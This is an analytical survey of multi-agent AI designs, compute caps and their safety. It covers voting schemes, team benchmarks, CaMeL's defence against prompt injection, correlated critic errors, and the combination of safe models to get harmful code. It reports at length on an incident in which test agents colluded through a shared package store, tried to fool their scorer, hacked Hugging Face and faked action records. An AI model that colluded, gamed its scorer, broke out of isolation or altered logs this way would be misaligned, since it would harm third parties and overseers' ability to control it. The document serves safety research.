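Running several subagents at once, each with several searches in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But the lead agent waits for the whole group to finish, so one slow search can delay everything. The lead agent also can't redirect a subagent that is researching the wrong thing.

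Small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave, according to Anthropic. This fits the earlier finding from drug discovery that developers can't simply swap components. If a system had five components, each updated once a month on a different day, developers would have to retest the whole system 60 times a year, compared with 12 times for a single model updated monthly. If they skipped a test, their latest safety results would be for an older version of the system.

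Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test, but much of that gain may come from the extra tokens. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

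### A hundred steps at 99%

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each of $s$ steps succeeds with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability $p^s$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Now suppose the system runs each step three times and keeps the answer that at least two of the runs give. The probability that a step succeeds rises to

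$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)\approx0.9997$$

and all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time, for triple the number of calls.

Developers could use the same 300 calls for three complete runs and compare only the final answers, but at least two of the three runs would be correct only about 30% of the time. Voting at every step is more reliable because it removes an error before the next step builds on it. This is a good engineering reason to divide long tasks, apart from making them readable.

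The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate and that errors are independent, both across steps and across the three votes on each step. It also assumes that software can detect when two answers agree, which is easy when the answers are numbers but hard when they are paragraphs. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because later steps in a real task can often detect and correct earlier mistakes.

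The assumption most likely to fail is that the votes are independent. If a tenth of the errors affect all three votes at once, the success rate falls from 97% to about 88%, and extra votes don't correct those errors.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a pile of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier experiments found that language models working alone could usually manage five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

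Their system, MAKER, makes fresh calls to a language model for every move. Each call includes a general procedure for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next step. For the full run, the team at Cognizant AI Lab used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that made an error on roughly one step in 1,000. Without voting, the run would have contained about 1,000 errors.

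MAKER keeps asking for answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the probability that all $s$ steps succeed is

$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p=0.999$ and just over a million steps, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task doesn't need many more votes per step. MAKER used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error.

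It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model kept repeating the same reasoning. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 votes. In the published examples of that step's two wrong answers, the model had misread which end of a list was the top of a pile.

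The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step had one correct answer, which they knew, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but using one would have defeated the purpose of the test.

They also tried a version in which language models decide how to divide the problem. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. This is a step towards more general use, but multiplication has a definite answer at every stage.

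Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps would also improve safety, because developers can restrict what each call sees and audit its output, and the calls have little opportunity to collude. This is convincing for MAKER, where a call that sees only the position of some disks can do little harm. The design also comes close to Conjecture's ideal of small models joined by readable steps. But the restriction didn't hurt MAKER's performance because the puzzle needs no other context. Writing a comment, Ngo's example, is much harder to divide this way because every sentence depends on a changing overall impression. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) warns that the smallest possible steps aren't always best, and recommends testing different divisions for each task.

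### Which tasks gain from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and software joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. The agents in a decentralised team debate one another, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

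They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Single agents and teams had the same tools and task instructions, and matched reasoning budgets. The table's figures for teams are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
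| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | about 0 | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another company filings and a third operational reports, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, and the messages about their work used up the budget. Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect on average.

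These results also support the suspicion that much of Anthropic's gain came from a larger budget. With equal budgets, a centralised team did no better than a single agent at web research, and a decentralised one did only 9% better. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and questions were different.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. There were exceptions, such as the office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a high single-agent score by 6%. If the pattern holds, teams will lose their performance advantage on more tasks as models improve. That would fit Shah's forecast that unified systems gradually take over tasks from structured ones. The best models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models probably exceed the 45%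 threshold on more of these tasks.

Coordination took many extra turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns on average, while a centralised team needed 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues' token figures are harder to interpret. They report that success per 1,000 tokens was about three times higher for single agents than for centralised teams, but the two had nearly equal average success rates and supposedly equal token budgets. The gap makes sense only if the budget left out some of the tokens spent on coordination.

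Token use also depends on the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building a web application used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Tokens per agent rose again in larger teams, and the total kept growing as teams got larger.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often teams failed, so they support oversight by an orchestrator less strongly than they seem to. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for single agents, so their failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. The orchestrator still seems useful as a checker, since centralised teams did better than independent ones on five of the six benchmarks.

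The results from teams of mixed models are the most difficult for a safety-minded designer. In centralised teams doing web research, the subagents' capability mattered more than the orchestrator's. This suggests that letting the strongest models plan and weaker ones act, which is one way to make an open agency safer, would hurt performance on such tasks. Centralised teams with mixed models also scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Using different models for proposing and criticising may therefore reduce performance, although Kim and colleagues tried only 13 mixtures on one benchmark.

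### How the teams fail

The best-known study of failures in such teams is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They observed that teams often do little better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and wanted to know why. They closely read 150 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST. They then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

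People could not label that many traces by hand, so a language model labeled most of them. Buteau reports in *multi agent systems fail like organizations* that the model's labels agreed with human experts' labels 94% of the time.

The 14 kinds fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares in a version of the study with about 200 traces:

- Specification problems made up 42% of failures. An agent might ignore its instructions, forget the earlier conversation or repeat a step it had already done.
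- Misalignment between agents accounted for 37%. Here the word means poor coordination, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent has said.
- Verification problems made up the remaining 21%. The team might stop too early, skip a check or approve a wrong answer.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that every framework failed often, on between 41% and 87% of tasks. It also reports that adding a check against the task's overall objective improved results by 15.6%. This gain is useful but leaves most failures in place, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that the problems needed more complex solutions.

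Not all of these failures come from dividing the work. A single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early, and the failure counts don't show how often it would have done so on the same tasks. The models included the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current systems probably fail less often. The second group of failures is the most informative about the effects of combining agents, because it includes failures a single agent can't have, such as ignoring another agent's advice.

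Stronger boundaries between agents change which failures occur. The frameworks in MAST let agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, as Drexler's services largely would. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, have no counterpart among these agents. But new failures appear, including agents not discovering that another agent has an ability they need, and making choices that depend on how requests or abilities are worded. Drexler's method of matching requests to services would have to avoid both.

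### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

Dividing a system adds overhead, but sometimes it also provides security that a single model can't. An assistant that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the assistant will read. A single model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together, and may follow either.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the report he requested in his last email. One model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds Bob's email, has a second model read it and extract the report's name, then looks up the file and sends it to Bob. The second model can't use any tools. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's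 passwords, the program won't forward them, because it has no step for doing so.

The attacker could still supply the name of a confidential file. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks it against a policy whenever the program uses a tool, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. A policy might require the user's approval before the assistant sends out any file whose name came from an email. A simple sandbox limits the tools a system can reach, so it would not stop this attack if the assistant is allowed to send email.

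The protection comes from ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. Like a formal proof, it covers only what someone has specified, so an assistant can obey every policy and still send Bob the wrong report. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove how information flows through a plan, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

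CaMeL also makes some useful tasks difficult. If a user writes "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the planner can't write the program without knowing what the email says, and letting it read the email would remove the protection. The assistant has to refuse the task, ask the user for more detail or accept some risk. CaMeL also uses extra tokens to write a separate plan and read each document with a second model. Somebody has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, users may get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

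That trade-off looks good for an assistant with access to a company's files and bank account, where most jobs follow a predictable pattern. It looks worse for open-ended research, where each finding determines the next search.

### Are small specialists cheaper?

If most steps are simple, developers could save money by giving them to small models. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, who work with NVIDIA, argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that the industry should do this. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

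"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" (2025) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain the smaller model for a new job in a few GPU-hours. An agent typically uses only a small part of a large model's abilities, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool, and always needs the output in the same format. Developers could record the calls to the large model in a working system and use them to train small models for the most frequent tasks.

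MAKER supports part of this argument. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what the whole task would cost with different models. Among the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest. gpt-oss-20B, an openly available model with 20 billion parameters, was cheaper still.

A cheaper model has to repeat more of its work, however. The expected number of calls per step in MAKER is approximately

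$$\frac{k}{2p-1}$$

where $k$ is the lead needed for the target success rate. For a 95% chance of completing the million-step puzzle, a model with one error in 1,000 needs about 3 calls per step. One that errs on a tenth of the steps needs 10, so it still saves money if each call costs a tenth as much. With a 40% error rate, it needs about 210 calls, and even a price 30 times lower doesn't make up for that. Small models are therefore a bargain on steps they nearly always get right, and they quickly become expensive on steps they find hard.

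The price gap can also be smaller than the difference in size suggests. In 2025, according to Meyerson and colleagues, one hosting company charged $0.20 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-20B and $0.60 for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model cost only three times as much, partly because just 22 billion of its parameters are active for any token. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, cost $3.00, or 15 times as much as gpt-oss-20B.

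Cost also depends on traffic. A general model can serve many customers from the same machines, while a private specialist may have a machine to itself. If the specialist would be 20 times cheaper on a busy machine but its own machine is idle 95% of the time, the saving disappears.

Belcak and colleagues mostly compare small models with large ones that newer models have since replaced, including GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The general models of 2026 are much more capable, which matters little for a step that a small model already performs almost perfectly but matters more when deciding whether to divide the job at all. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per call and needs 30 calls for a job. If a newer general model can do the job in one call, the divided version costs 50% more. If the general model also needs several calls and retries, the small one may be cheaper.

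Specialist models are therefore cheaper for frequent, repetitive steps, while general models are cheaper for varied work or jobs they can do in a few calls. A small specialist is also closer to the bounded component Drexler had in mind in 2019, since it probably has fewer abilities its task doesn't need.

But cheap systems are unlikely to consist only of specialist models. Belcak and colleagues recommend using small models by default and calling a large one when a task needs general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes a similar recommendation and lists safety-critical judgement among the tasks for the large model. In such a system, most calls would go to small models that developers can test and limit fairly easily, but the large, general model would still make many of the most consequential decisions.

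## 2024-2026: When bounded parts form an unsafe whole

The safety case for a divided system depends on the whole being about as safe as tests of its components suggest. But components that check each other may all miss the same problem, and components that are harmless separately may do harm together. Researchers have found evidence of both failures in experiments, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents jointly attacked a real company.

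### Three critics and one blind spot

Suppose three critics review every plan, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss a bad plan only once in 1,000 times. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses have a common cause, such as a false belief that all three learned from the same text. The common cause hides 5% of bad plans from the whole panel. Each critic independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, which brings its total to 10%. The probability that all three miss a bad plan is then

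$$0.05+0.95\times0.053^3\approx0.050$$

or about one in 20. The panel is only twice as good as a single critic, and seven more critics with the same blind spot would leave the rate at one in 20. One extra critic whose misses had nothing to do with the others' would cut it to one in 200, even if that critic also missed 10%.

Testing each critic separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one catches 90% of bad plans either way. Developers have to run all the critics on the same bad plans and count how many plans every critic misses.

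### How often models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that compared teams of agents) looked for shared mistakes in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, where questions usually had nine wrong answers, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

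Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers tempt both people and models more than others. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. In the first set, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Still, if both companies' models are very good, a developer who wants independent critics probably gains less than expected by using another company's model.

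Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have deserved to be turned down everywhere, but the result shows that a twentieth model's ranking can add little to the other 19.

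Shared mistakes also affect checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model accepted the mistakes it would have made itself, and so overrated weaker models. This raises $m$ in $P(\text{failure})=p\cdot m$. Suppose a checker would also miss half of the questions the proposer gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the checker accepts 30% of the proposer's wrong answers, compared with 17% if they match on 33%.

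A second study adjusts more carefully for accuracy. If two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right, they will give the same answer about 81% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much of the remaining possible agreement occurs:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

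Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from unrelated mistakes. If the two models in the example agree on 90% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.47. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that $\kappa$ was higher among the more capable ones. Question difficulty explained little of this difference.

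Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

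These results are about exam questions, so they don't show how often two critics would miss the same flaw in a plan for a factory. A critic that runs its own simulation also has information that a shared false belief can't change, as MADDIE's Evaluator does from its measurement software. But the trend is unhelpful for open agencies, because people will rely most on AI critics when the planner is too capable for people to check, and the mistakes of the most capable models seem to be the least independent.

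### Harm from models that behave well

A system can also do harm when none of its components makes a mistake. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies harmful tasks that have a difficult but innocent part and an easy but harmful part. A leading model would refuse the whole task, and a weaker open model would attempt it but fail. A user can still get the task done by giving the innocent part to the leading model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

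In one test, models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded in at most about 3% of 300 cases alone but in 43% together, the largest gain of any pair. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model like Llama, succeeded in 25% alone and at most 31% with help. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude wrote the test questions and GPT-4 graded the results, but this can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

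Claude 3 Opus didn't break its rule of refusing harmful requests in these combinations, yet the pair did the harmful job. This is direct evidence that a system may be unsafe even when its parts are safe. Drexler's toxin alarm has the same weakness. A monitor can't always judge the requests together, because if the user runs the open model on a private computer, the company behind the leading model sees only the harmless requests.

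Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test new models in combination with existing ones, and repeat the tests as others release new models. In 2025 one public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 models, which gives about two million possible pairs. A developer could instead test each new model with the few strongest open ones. That would probably find much of the risk from pairs but could miss harm that requires three or more models.

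### General ability without a general agent

In those experiments, someone deliberately combined the models to cause harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers what might happen without such a plan. It argues that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, and cites Drexler's services model as a precedent. Drexler had warned of agent-like behaviour in coupled services, and the paper goes further by treating the network itself as a hazard that needs its own safeguards.

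Tomašev and colleagues expect the lower cost of specialist models to push developers toward networks of specialized agents. Common protocols already make it easier for agents to find and call each other. A better coordinating program could suddenly make the network more capable without any change to the models, and developers who tested only the models would miss this. People might not notice that a patchwork AGI existed, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely complete tasks none of their members can do alone.

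They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the network, and regulation from outside. The market rules are the most detailed. Agents would work in a closed environment with a few controlled connections to the outside world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit, which it would lose if it misbehaved. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the agents if, for example, transactions between them suddenly increased.

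Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of an opaque thought process. This is Drexler's functional transparency applied to an economy, and it works only if agents keep to the visible channels. The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The network is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection gives agents a possible way out. There may be too many transactions for people to review each one. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers from careful ones.

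Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the four layers protect the network well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That assumption may be too optimistic for agents that are good at breaking into computers. An agent that can escape from a closed environment may also be able to alter the logs, so containment and monitoring would fail together. Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in being able to use copies of one model as agents, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But this is a serious disadvantage for an overseer who relies on agents to report each other.

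### The attack on Hugging Face

Seven months later, a much cruder network of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work in isolation, but they got software packages from a shared internal store.

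In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next. They found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the store. About 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were trying to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of those already active on the board.

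According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, obtained credentials for other systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this the "first known case" of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

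Most of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had worked out early how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

The agents also divided themselves by role. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Some recruited agents that had little computing budget left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Others coordinated the attack. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as outside their assigned task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

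Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even working for a long time. This resembles the warning sign for a patchwork AGI, although the group's achievements were nearly all in hacking. The agents often duplicated work or came into conflict. They hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

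### Checks that failed together

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages in the store in May, and an internal team noticed some of them around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

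Staff could read the messages passing between the agents, so the system had some functional transparency. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise how important the messages were. An overseer who can read the messages also needs to understand them and have the authority to stop the system.

The separation between agents and their separation from the internet both depended on the store, so they were not independent safeguards. The store supplied software, carried the agents' messages and, once the agents had found its security flaws, gave them a route to the internet. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

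About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The examples they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they showed that components could alter the evidence an overseer would use. Drexler's monitoring would therefore need logs that the monitored systems can't change.

The investigation itself relied on a checker that wasn't independent. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents, to do most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but say they might have missed them.

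### Does the attack count against open agencies?

OpenAI's tests lacked most of what Drexler thought would make collusion difficult, as well as the human decisions in his open agency model.

| Condition in an open agency | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| The systems differ from each other | About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model |
| Designers limit communication | Agents could write to a shared store |
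| Systems keep little memory between jobs | Many agents ran for days, and their messages remained after they stopped |
| Some systems look for faults in others' plans | All or nearly all of the agents had the same kind of task |
| People choose which plan to carry out | Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack |
| Monitors can halt the work | Alerts in June didn't stop the tests |

The earlier message board had also existed during part of the research model's training. So the agents shared a history as well as a network, and they may have learned from that history to look for each other.

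So this was a large number of unitary agents running side by side, which organised themselves once they could communicate, rather than an open agency. In the earlier inequality, a system stays silent when $s\,g>r$. The tests gave agents no known reward for exposing a plot, so $r$ was close to zero, and the agents were mostly copies, so $s$ was probably high. Drexler's argument gives no reason to expect honesty in that case. But the incident only weakly supports his argument, because so many of its conditions were missing at once that nobody can tell which would have prevented the attack.

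The incident is stronger evidence against easily built imitations of an open agency. The easiest multi-agent system to build uses copies of one model with different prompts, shared files and long-running agents, as many research and coding products do. Those products have protections that OpenAI's tests lacked. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is the company's own result, and a low attack rate per agent may not be enough when agents can share what they find. One agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others soon joined in.

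The attack would also worry the designer of a real open agency because the agents' isolation existed mainly on paper. A store for software packages is an ordinary service, and an open agency would need something similar for its plans, reports and reusable designs. If its components are good at finding security flaws, its designers have to assume the components will test every shared service for ways to send messages.

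The other concerns bounded tasks. Drexler argued that a system with a limited job would waste effort by acquiring more resources. Each agent in these tests had a limited job and budget, but when the job was impossible within the rules, gaining more access was a sensible way to improve the score. Such tasks are common in ordinary work too. The first message in May came from an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach. Developers could reduce this incentive by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, as long as the agents don't learn to give up too easily.

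According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls. OpenAI also plans to change how it trains its models and to monitor their written reasoning more closely.

A direct test of Drexler's conditions would be fairly simple to design. Developers could give agents impossible tasks in a fully simulated network with a hidden way to communicate, then change one condition at a time. They could compare a group of copies of one model with a group of models from five companies, or reward some agents for reporting misconduct. If the mixed group colluded as often as the copies, diversity would be a much weaker safeguard than Drexler hoped. The evidence on shared mistakes makes that a real possibility.

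## 2023-2026: Would limits on compute favour transparent designs?

Systems that people can read or divide usually cost more than opaque ones, so developers have little commercial reason to build them. Some people hope that limits on computing power could give them one. In 2025, one advocate of such limits accepted that a system of readable modules might take more engineering than one enormous network, but argued that a limit would rule out the enormous network and make the safer design the practical one. Whether he is right depends a lot on what the law limits.

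### Five things a law could limit

Of the limits on compute, a limit on training runs does the most to encourage systems of parts. It caps the FLOP that may be used to train one model. A developer who reaches the cap can't get a better model by making it bigger, but can still train other models, call them more often or improve the scaffold. If the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP and a company has enough chips for $10^{27}$, it could train 100 different models and combine them.

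A limit on inference, the computation a system does while people use it, has nearly the opposite effect, because it favours designs that finish a job in few calls. Anthropic's teams of agents use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, so a company with a fixed allowance could finish only about a quarter as many jobs with teams. Critics, monitors and repeated votes would also use up the allowance, which gives a developer a reason to cut them.

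A third option is to limit model size, the number of parameters. Developers would respond by training small networks for longer or running them several times, and neither makes a network more readable. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) reports that several outputs from a small code-writing model can match or beat a larger model on the same budget. How the law counts parameters could matter more than the limit. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, so the law would strongly favour those models if it counted only nonzero weights, but not if it counted every weight.

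Governments could also limit the total number of chips. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. But a chip shortage makes compute more valuable, which puts the designs that need the most of it at a disadvantage first.

Governments could limit how many chips may connect to each other at high speed. Large training runs need fast connections, so the limit would make a single huge run impractical but still let developers train many small models in separate clusters. It would favour systems made of loosely coupled parts without reducing the total supply of chips.

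### Reporting thresholds and caps

A compute cap forbids using more than a set number of FLOP to train or run a system. A reporting threshold only creates duties, such as telling a regulator about the run or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Most of the FLOP figures in public debate are reporting thresholds.

| Limit | Kind | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP, European Union | Threshold for extra duties | In force |
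| $10^{26}$ FLOP, 2023 US executive order | Reporting threshold | Rescinded |
| US export controls on advanced chips | Limit on chips for some countries | In force |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP of training or $10^{18}$ FLOP a second in use | Reporting threshold | Proposed in 2025 |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP of training or $10^{20}$ FLOP a second in use | Cap | Proposed in 2025 |

No government appears to have imposed a hard cap on training compute. A threshold gives developers a mild reason to stay below it, but the same duties apply to a readable model and an opaque one of the same size.

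The last two rows come from the advocate who hoped that limits would favour readable modules. He chose a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP because it was more than any model had used in training at the time, and he wanted an international agency to lower it if algorithms improved. To enforce the cap, chips would run only with regular permission from a regulator.

His speed limit is generous. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token a network writes. A model with 290 billion parameters could then write about 170 million tokens a second within the limit, enough for more than three million agents at 50 tokens a second each. About 1,200 agents used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if their model had been ten times larger, their writing would have used less than 1% of the limit. The limit is aimed at runaway superintelligence and would do little to restrain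 groups of that size.

His way of counting training compute is stricter than a limit on single runs because it includes the training of every network that contributes to an output, even a larger model that only supplied training data. Without such a rule, a company could use far more compute than the cap allows to train a large model it never releases, then sell a small model trained to copy the large one's answers, a technique called distillation.

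But this way of counting also discourages diversity. Eleven separately trained models of $10^{26}$ FLOP each would break the $10^{27}$ cap if they all contributed to one answer, whereas eleven copies of one model would count only once. The law would therefore give designers of an open agency a reason to use copies, even though the agency needs critics that don't share the planner's blind spots.

### How little compute a narrow task needs

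The case for capping computing power is strongest if useful services need little of it, because a cap would then block giant general models without restricting the services. An estimate in section 40 of Drexler's report supports this premise. His reference machine could do $10^{15}$ operations a second and cost about $150,000 in 2017. Google's translation system needed roughly $10^{11}$ operations a second, or one ten-thousandth of the machine's capacity, to translate at a human pace of one sentence a second.

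He then guessed that a person translating at the same shallow level, with vocabulary, grammar and idiom but no deeper understanding, uses about 1% of the brain's activity. The machine's capacity relative to the brain's is the ratio of the two fractions:

$$R=\frac{10^{-2}}{10^{-4}}=100$$

The same method gave Drexler ratios of 100 for recognising images and 1,000 for transcribing speech. Its weak point is the guess about how much of the brain's activity each task uses. If translation used only 0.01%, the ratio would be 1. Estimates based on simulating neurons give far lower ratios, down to one ten-millionth for a detailed simulation, although Drexler would reply that a machine needn't copy neurons to do their work.

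His training figure is more useful for assessing compute caps. He estimated that training the translation system took about $10^{21}$ FLOP, which the reference machine could do in 12 days. A cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP would allow a run 10,000 times larger.

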